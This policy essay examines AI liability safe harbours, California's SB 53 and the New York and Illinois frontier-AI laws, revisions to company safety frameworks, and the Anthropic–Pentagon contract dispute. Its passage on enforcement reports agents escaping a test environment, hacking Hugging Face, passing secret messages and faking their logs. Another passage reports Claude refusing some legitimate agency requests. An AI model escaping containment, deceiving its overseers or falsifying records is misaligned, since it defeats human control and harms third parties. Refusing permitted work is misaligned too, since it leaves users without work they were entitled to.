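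Suppose an extra test, which the code doesn't require, costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The test reduces expected harm by $5 million. If s is the share of the harm that the developer still expects to pay for, and Δp is the fall in the chance of an accident, then fear of lawsuits will persuade it to run the test when

cost < s × Δp × harm.

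A developer with no protection expects to pay in full, so it saves $5 million by running the test and does so. If victims can overcome a presumption in two cases out of five, the developer saves $2 million and still runs the test. Under immunity it saves nothing, and its only reasons to test are its reputation, its customers or its conscience. In this example, the developer no longer has a financial reason to test once s falls below 0.2. The objection is therefore serious for immunity and affirmative defences, but much less so for a weak presumption or a rule about evidence.

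Supporters reply that a code's standards can be raised as knowledge improves. But until the code is revised, a developer gains nothing by exceeding it, and companies that hold certificates have a reason to resist a stricter code. Under the first version of SB 813, the Attorney General could have dismissed a certifier whose methods had become obsolete, but could not have changed the certifier's plan.

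A better reply is to limit the protection to the risks the code covers, as Article 40 of the AI Act does. The van's audit covered only daylight, so it would not protect the developer from a claim about an accident at dusk. The developer would have a reason to investigate other dangers and ask for a broader audit. But it would also have less certainty, because courts would have to decide which risks the audit covered.

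For the largest disasters, a shield takes away less than the formula suggests, because the developer could not pay for all the harm anyway. A demanding audit might do more for safety than the liability it replaced, and this is probably the best argument for a safe harbour against catastrophic risk. The argument doesn't support a bill like SB 3444, which required only documents that the developer would write itself.

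### The record in children's privacy

The United States has run a safe harbour for children's privacy for about 25 years. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Industry groups may write their own codes and submit them to the Federal Trade Commission for approval. A company that follows an approved code counts as complying with the Commission's rules. The code must give children "substantially the same or greater protections", so it may be stricter than those rules but not much weaker.

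The main weakness has been supervision of the groups that run the codes. TRUSTe, one of the first, awarded privacy seals to websites and said it rechecked each site every year. In 2014 the Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. That case covered several kinds of seal, including the one for children's sites. In 2017 TRUSTe paid New York State another $100,000 over poor checks for tracking technology on children's sites.

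In 2021 the Commission removed a group from its approved list for the first time. Commission staff had warned the group, Aristotle International, that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough, and Aristotle withdrew from the scheme. Aristotle's members could no longer rely on its code to show that they complied.

The Commission has since tightened the scheme with rules, adopted in 2025, that require the groups to publish lists of their members and report more about how they discipline them. The cases show that a certifier can neglect its checks for years before the regulator acts, though not whether member sites treated children worse than other sites did. Such neglect is a serious problem if the certificate covers a model that could cause a catastrophe.

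### Combining a safe harbour with a one-way rule

A safe harbour need not weaken stricter private agreements. It can settle what the regulator will accept while a one-way rule protects any promise that goes further. A statute with a vague duty to test models adequately could add:

> (1) The regulator shall presume that a developer that follows an approved code has tested its models adequately for the risks that the code covers, unless the developer knew of a danger and did not correct it. (2) In a claim by an injured person, following the code is evidence of care but does not decide the case. (3) The regulator may approve a code only if it protects the public at least as well as this Act. Each approval lasts two years. (4) A contract term or public commitment that gives more protection than this Act or the code remains binding. A term that gives less protection than this Act is void. (5)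 A stricter term is not by itself proof that this Act requires the same of everyone.

The van's developer would lose the presumption under part 1 because it knew about the near misses. Under part 2, the family could show a jury those records, and the developer could respond with its audit.

Suppose a bank's contract with a developer requires a security test that the code does not. A developer that skipped the test could still satisfy the regulator, but the bank could sue it for breach of contract.

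Once a developer has promised one customer an extra test, an injured stranger can argue that any careful developer would run that test for everyone. Developers that feared this argument might refuse to promise more than the code requires. Under Part 5, the stranger could still use the promise as evidence, but would need more than the promise to show that leaving out the test broke the law.

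## The case for holding companies to the safeguards they set themselves

California requires the largest AI developers to write their own safety rules and can fine them for breaking those rules. The rules don't need outside approval, unlike the code behind a typical safe harbour, which a regulator approves. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three together as a de facto national standard.

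### What SB 53 makes binding

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects listed in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models the company uses only internally.

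The law does not set thresholds or specify how strong a safeguard must be. A developer that promises a month of outside testing and one that promises a day could both comply, as long as each keeps its promise.

Under the act, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The California Legislature also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It made an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not for failures to comply with a framework.

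The developer may rewrite the framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need any official to accept the justification. If a framework promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, a company that stops testing after two weeks breaks the law. It can avoid this by first amending the framework to promise two weeks, provided it publishes the change on time.

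SB 53's framework duty is therefore not a one-way rule, because the company sets the level and may lower it openly.

The 30-day deadline for publishing a change also runs from the date of the change, so the public may learn of it late. A developer could weaken its framework on March 1, release a model on March 2 and publish the new text on March 31. The report it must publish with the model might reveal the change sooner, because it has to summarise the steps the developer took under the framework. SB 53 does not say which version binds the company before the new text is published. A provision that no change takes effect until it is published would settle this.

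A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. It equals about 18 hours' revenue for a developer at the act's threshold of $500 million a year. If two more weeks of testing would cost a developer $20 million in delayed sales, it would not wait just to avoid a single fine. A court might find several violations in one episode, since the act doesn't define where one ends and the next begins. Still, the law probably relies more on embarrassment than on fines.

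### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act contains the same duty to publish and follow a framework, the same yearly review and the same 30-day rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version that the legislature passed in 2025 also barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was a true minimum, because no company could remove it by editing its own framework. The 2026 amendment dropped it. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer's first violation can cost it at most $1 million, where the 2025 version allowed $10 million, and the limit for repeat violations is $3 million instead of $30 million.

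New York's financial regulator can write rules to implement the act, a broad power that California's agency lacks. The New York regulator could perhaps require developers to state the thresholds in their frameworks in measurable terms. A rule that set how strong the safeguards must be would be easier to challenge in court, because the act leaves that choice to the developer.

Illinois added a requirement for outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the auditor to describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, which include the developer following its own framework.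 The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Such an audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised. It does not assess whether the company should have promised a better one, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Illinois also lets companies weaken their frameworks on the same terms as California does.

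### When breaking a promise is deception

Elsewhere in the United States, the main legal tool against a broken safety promise is the law on deception, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The Commission must show that a misleading statement was about something that affects consumers' choices, but it does not have to show that the company meant to mislead.

Deception law works better for statements about the present than for promises about the future. A developer that tells customers it tests every model for hacking ability, and doesn't, has a serious legal problem. But in July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, and *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. To win a deception case, a regulator would have to show that the announcement was misleading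 when OpenAI made it and that it mattered to people buying the company's products. Under SB 53, if a promise like that were in a developer's framework, the regulator would only have to show that the developer broke it.

Deception law usually lets a company change its promises for the future, but not always for customers who relied on the old ones. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Gateway Learning, which sold Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. The Commission alleged that applying the new policy to the old data was unfair. By analogy, a developer might be free to promise less for its next model but not to drop a safeguard existing customers had paid for.

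The Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can if the company later breaks a settlement order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order that stemmed from earlier broken privacy promises. Penalties can come sooner under state law. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. Ten thousand of them could cost a company $25 million, far more than SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

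But deception law can't make a company promise anything, so a developer that fears lawsuits can say less. SB 53 improves on the older law mainly by not letting developers stay silent.

### Why let developers set the level?

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that moves faster than prescriptive rules. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 quotes the passage in which he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

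Because developers see failed tests first, they can also write safeguards against dangers that nobody outside the company has noticed. Developers may disagree about which dangers matter. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a main category of catastrophic risk in April 2025, and Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. A legislature writing one list for both companies would have had to decide which company was right.

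Under the 30-day rule, a company that cuts its testing must publish the revised framework and give a reason that journalists, rivals and its own staff can examine. California also protects safety staff who report that their company has broken the act, and the framework gives them a written standard to cite.

However, making changes visible helps only if somebody reacts, and customers may not react to a change that mainly endangers other people. A competitor can even cite one company's open retreat as a reason to weaken its own safeguards. A statutory floor limits how far this can go. Under SB 53, the only limit is the duty to address all ten subjects.

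### Vague promises are hard to break

A lawyer who knows that a broken promise could cost $1 million will prefer "we use outside testing where appropriate" to "outside experts will test every model for four weeks". Almost nothing would violate the first version. The law could therefore leave companies that make precise commitments worse off than those that avoid them.

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 led to a dispute over unclear wording in OpenAI's own safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary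 only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

OpenAI said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. SB 53 required nothing more if that was only a clarification, but if it was a material change, the company had 30 days to publish a revised framework and a justification. A developer that can interpret its own rules at release can weaken them without formally amending them. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, so even a clear rule would have left much to the company's judgement.

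In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. Separating the two documents lets a company keep its most ambitious promises out of the one it expects the state to enforce. California could dispute that separation, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough to cover both documents. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may also cover the voluntary policy.

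Supporters of the design can reply that company frameworks contained plenty of vague language before any statute made them enforceable, so the law can't be the only cause of vagueness. Vagueness is also visible, so a bank comparing two developers can ask why one gives a number and the other doesn't.

A legislature can also require companies to state their safeguards precisely without deciding how strict those safeguards must be. It could require each framework to name the test for each threshold, the person who decides whether a model has crossed it, and the minimum number of days of outside testing. A company could set that minimum at zero but could not write "as appropriate". Courts often interpret an unclear standard contract against the party that wrote it, and a statute could apply the same rule to frameworks. Under that rule, the ambiguity OpenAI described would have been interpreted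 against OpenAI.

### How voluntary promises have fared

Companies had been making such promises for more than two years before SB 53 took effect, with mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded the 16 companies that had signed the commitments the White House began collecting in 2023. It used a rubric based on the eight commitments and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%.

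The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company might guard its weights well but say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves, and still score zero on the rubric. The study therefore shows that outsiders could not tell whether 11 companies had kept this promise, not that those companies left their weights unprotected. Mandatory publication and the Illinois audit can reduce this problem.

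The pledge at the Seoul summit in 2024 was easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. METR counted twelve published frameworks, which suggests that eight signatories had not published one.

Some companies have reported their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its policy's deadline. The delay was minor, but it shows the value of setting a specific deadline, since nobody could have identified the delay as a breach of a promise to test "regularly".

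### What the revisions changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have all changed several times. Some revisions added safeguards, some removed them, and a few did both.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Longest interval between rounds of testing rises from three months to six | Weaker on frequency |
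| February 2025 | Google | Recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, but says its adoption of the framework may depend on other companies | More detailed, but conditional |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Adds a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme | Stronger |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removes the "low" and "medium" risk levels | Mostly reworded |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion from its tracked risks and allows adjustments if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Weaker |
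| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard must stop | Weaker |
| September 2025 | Google | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation and extends safety reviews to some internal uses | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces its promise to pause with more conditional language and adds regular risk reports | Weaker on pausing, stronger on disclosure |
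| November 2026 | OpenAI | Requires a review before staff can use a research model and another before release | Stronger |

OpenAI's removal of two risk levels mattered less than it seemed to, because neither level had required special safeguards before release and a "high" rating still did. The clause about rivals did change what the company had promised. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

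Those conditions make the clause narrower than general permission to match the least careful competitor. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A company could also satisfy the last condition by being only slightly more careful than a rival that had taken almost no care. Google's language on other companies is less specific, so it would be even harder for an outsider to tell when Google had broken its commitment.

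OpenAI's newest changes followed an attack in July 2026, when its experimental agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, the company said it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. These measures go beyond what SB 53 requires. A regulator could enforce promises this specific if they appeared in a framework, but the company could later withdraw them.

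Anthropic's 2026 revision is the largest retreat in the table. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training or release if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the industry should do. According to *Time*, the company would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised risk reports every three to six months and a published list of safety goals, but described those goals as targets, not firm commitments.

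Outsiders noticed this change at once, and Anthropic published its reasons even though it regarded the policy as voluntary. This weakens the claim that a law is needed to reveal when a prominent company loosens its safeguards. The 30-day rule probably matters more for developers that get less press attention.

### Two retreats under a no-weakening clause

A legislature could amend SB 53 so that a developer may strengthen its framework but never weaken it. If the amendment had covered the Responsible Scaling Policy, it would have affected Anthropic's two revisions in quite different ways.

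The longer testing interval is the simpler case. The clause would have kept the shorter one, so that

binding interval = min(3 months, 6 months) = 3 months.

Anthropic had argued that more time would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. If so, the clause would have led to more tests but worse ones. The company could have responded by running a basic test every three months and a thorough one every six. That would have taken some extra staff time, which would have been an irritation but not a serious obstacle.

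The stakes are much higher for the promise to pause. The clause would have required Anthropic to stop when its safeguards fell behind, even if its competitors continued. The public would most want the promise to hold in that situation, because a promise to pause is worth little if the company can cancel it as soon as pausing becomes expensive. Anthropic answered that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

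Whoever is right about that, the clause would have bound the company that promised most, but not companies that had promised nothing. A company that foresaw this in 2023 would have had good reason not to make the promise. A statutory duty to pause that covered every frontier developer would avoid much of this unfairness, though developers would still face competition from abroad. The case for forbidding companies to weaken their safeguards is therefore stronger for minimums that apply to all of them than for promises that one company made voluntarily.

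One compromise would be a waiting period, with a weaker framework applying only to models released at least 60 days after its publication. A company then could not lower a standard just before a model was due to meet it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on May 14, 2025 and released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard, eight days later. With a 60-day wait, the older, broader standard would have applied to that release.

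### Enforcement so far

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. When the Midas Project made its allegation in February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

The Hugging Face attack then tested the law's separate duty to report serious incidents. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. SB 53 covers incidents that cause death or injury, the realisation of a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so the attack arguably fell into the last category. But the deception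 must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act leaves that judgement open. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company in November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

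The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If a court finds that the assurances were misleading, the case will show that general consumer law can enforce safety promises without a special AI statute.

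The nuisance claim treats unsafe testing as a danger to the public, regardless of what the company has promised. It could lead to a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. California's first major case against a frontier developer therefore seeks to hold the company both to its own statements and to something closer to a legal minimum.

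When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he also signed a separate binding agreement with the company that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI can revise its framework by publishing a new one, but it would normally need the state's consent to change the agreement.

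Enforcing company promises also takes people who can understand the evidence. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that Bonta's office has said it plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for instance, the state would have to judge whether OpenAI's proxy tests fairly measured the model's autonomy. California has no yearly audit to help it, and the first audits in Illinois are not due until 2028.

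## The case against private limits that go beyond the law

Every design so far allows a developer to promise more protection than the law requires. Some officials and policy groups object when that extra protection means forbidding a customer from doing something legal, especially when the customer is an elected government.

### Why a supplier should not forbid a lawful use

The main argument, made in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, and Congress can refuse to fund the weapon, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. On this view, an AI developer has no more right to decide how the army uses its product than a truck manufacturer does, and a developer that thinks a legal use is dangerous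 should try to persuade Congress, like anyone else.

The second argument is about reliability. The America First Policy Institute says a supplier that can withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. In 2025 Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A military unit under fire might not have time to wait for a similar fix.

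The third argument is that a few companies could make public policy by contract. Suppose the developers of the three best AI models all prohibit their use for virology. A public laboratory with every permit the law requires couldn't use any of them for that research, although no legislature had voted to stop it. This could happen without the developers coordinating. The argument applies to private customers too, and it gets stronger as the best models become harder to replace.

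### The Pentagon memo and the civilian clause

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo giving his department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this language gives up any of its own restrictions that go beyond the law. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads that phrase as covering safeguards inside the model as well as contract terms.

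The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed something similar for civilian purchases in March. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing a request because of the seller's "discretionary policies", and it overrode any conflicting seller's terms.

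The draft left some room for restrictions. It did not require a seller to retrain its model, so it was unclear what would happen if the refusals came from training. An agency could also accept a restriction by agreeing with the seller to change the licence for a particular order.

They could not use that option to change the seller's duty to report security incidents within 72 hours, though a seller could still promise to report within 24. The same clause therefore set a floor for incident reporting and, unless the agency agreed otherwise, a ceiling on use restrictions.

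Industry objected, and GSA published a much narrower version in June. The new licence covered only the purposes set out in each contract and only the system's commercially available features (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final clause took effect on October 19 with further changes that industry groups had requested. GSA issued it as a deviation from its normal purchasing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026).

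The final clause mainly protects government data in large language models. It also overrides a seller's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Its effect on usage restrictions depends on the licence. A ban on surveillance conflicts with a licence for any lawful purpose, but need not conflict with a licence to summarise benefit claims.

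### Anthropic keeps two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) did not treat those terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

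That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

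On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

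Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about their contract talks and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

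### OpenAI signs

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement allowed "any lawful use" and defined the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by reference to existing law and Defense Department policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

After protests from users and AI company employees, Altman announced amendments by March 2. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

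Tillipman finds two weaknesses in this wording. The first is the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it returns profiles of 400 Americans. The government could say it had not intended to watch them. The second is the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which seems to tie the ban to laws that the government itself interprets. Anthropic had wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce.

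OpenAI says its best protection is technical. The models run only in the cloud, and the company says it keeps control of the software that monitors their use, so it could block a prohibited request immediately instead of complaining later. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful safeguard in the deal. But she asks which term would prevail if the software blocked something lawful, and Hegseth's memo suggests the department would expect OpenAI to allow the use. Altman also told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

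The Pentagon found another supplier, OpenAI, the same day, which weakens the claim that AI companies can impose policy on the government by contract. But Claude was harder to replace in practice. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend on it so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A supplier with no close substitute therefore has leverage, at least for a time.

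### Two courts disagree

Anthropic brought two cases because the government had relied on two statutes. The statute at issue in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American company in a contract dispute.

The California court blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the other case, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have judges managing military purchases during a war.

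On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. It also rejected the government's main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once the military had deployed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what the military asked it. But the judge accepted that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

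The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample grounds for seeing a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from performing government tasks more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation.

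The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any government work, and the department acted only after the company refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric". The California judge treated this as evidence of his motive, while the majority treated it as colourful language about a business dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, finding that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech question.

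The majority's concern about reliability is reasonable when refusals are built into the model, because they remain wherever the model is used. The concern is much weaker for the two restrictions that caused the dispute. The California court found that these were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude might still have refused a military request because of its training, but signing an "all lawful uses" term would not have changed that.

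The majority also worried that AI models are unpredictable. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description is fair, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind.

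The trade group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors less certain of what counts as a supply-chain risk. Frazier criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe different threats.

Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases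 since 2018.

### How little "lawful" may rule out

Tillipman agrees with the Pentagon's defenders that contracts are a poor way to make public policy. A contract binds only its parties, and they can rewrite it without public debate, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did over a weekend. But she concludes that Congress and the courts should settle these questions, whereas the "any lawful use" policy removes private limits before public ones exist to replace them.

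The uses open to a government agency are

uses open to the agency = uses the law allows − uses the contract forbids.

An "any lawful use" term removes contractual limits that go beyond the law, so its effect depends on how much the law already forbids. Suppose no statute stops an agency from buying the location records of a million phones and having a model write a daily profile of each owner. A contractual ban on mass surveillance would then be the main obstacle, and the "any lawful use" term would remove it. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes would still apply, but the agency interprets them when it acts, and a court may not review that interpretation for years, if ever.

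This also weakens the argument from democratic authority. The "any lawful use" policy came from a cabinet secretary's memo. If Congress had debated and authorised autonomous weapons, a supplier that tried to prevent their use would be obstructing an elected legislature. But when Congress has not considered a use, its legality doesn't show that voters or their representatives approve of it.

Private limits are weak protection too. Under ordinary federal purchasing rules, a contractor that objects to what the government is doing must usually keep working and claim money later. Tillipman says many of the Pentagon's AI deals reportedly fall outside those rules, in which case the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. It could try to withdraw the model, but only after the use it objected to had happened. The model may also reach the military through another company's product, under a contract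 the developer did not write.

The virology laboratory has a stronger complaint than the Pentagon because it has much less power to get what it needs. If a legislature thought developers were blocking valuable research, it could require them to serve licensed laboratories under suitable security. Such a law would override one private restriction openly and after debate, and leave in place the other restrictions that go beyond the law.

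### What a statute would have to add

A one-way rule makes a stronger safeguard valid if the parties agree to it, but it does not require anyone to agree. The model clause proposed earlier, which protects contract terms stricter than the statute, would not have helped Anthropic. The department demanded a new contract without the company's restrictions, and nobody asked a court to strike them out.

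A customer that dislikes a developer's terms, such as a bank, can buy from someone else, but it can't label the developer a national security risk or order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with it. Anthropic feared that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A threat on that scale can remove a safeguard from the market even though no law prohibits the safeguard.

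The First Amendment may not prevent this. If the D.C. Circuit's reasoning stands, refusing a contract term is not the same as speaking, so a statute would have to protect the refusal itself. Congress could write:

> (1) An agency may decline to buy or use an AI system because the supplier restricts its use, but it may not, for that reason, designate the supplier a security risk, exclude it from unrelated work or direct others to stop dealing with it. (2) A supplier must disclose every restriction before the sale, including any it has trained into the system. If a dispute over a restriction ends the contract, the supplier must keep the system available on the existing terms for 180 days. (3) No agency may use an AI system to attack a person unless a human has approved that attack. No contract may waive this limit.

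Part 1 would let the Pentagon choose OpenAI and keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. But it would prohibit Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Officials could claim they acted for another reason, so Congress might borrow SB 53's burden of proof for whistleblower cases and make the agency prove that claim.

The legal floor has to be a federal law, because California's SB 53 already gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and states generally can't dictate how federal agencies buy things.

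Part 2 addresses the worry about reliability. Before depending on a model, the military would know what the model would refuse. A supplier also could not cut off service during an operation. The 180-day period matches the time the Pentagon gave its staff to remove Anthropic's products.

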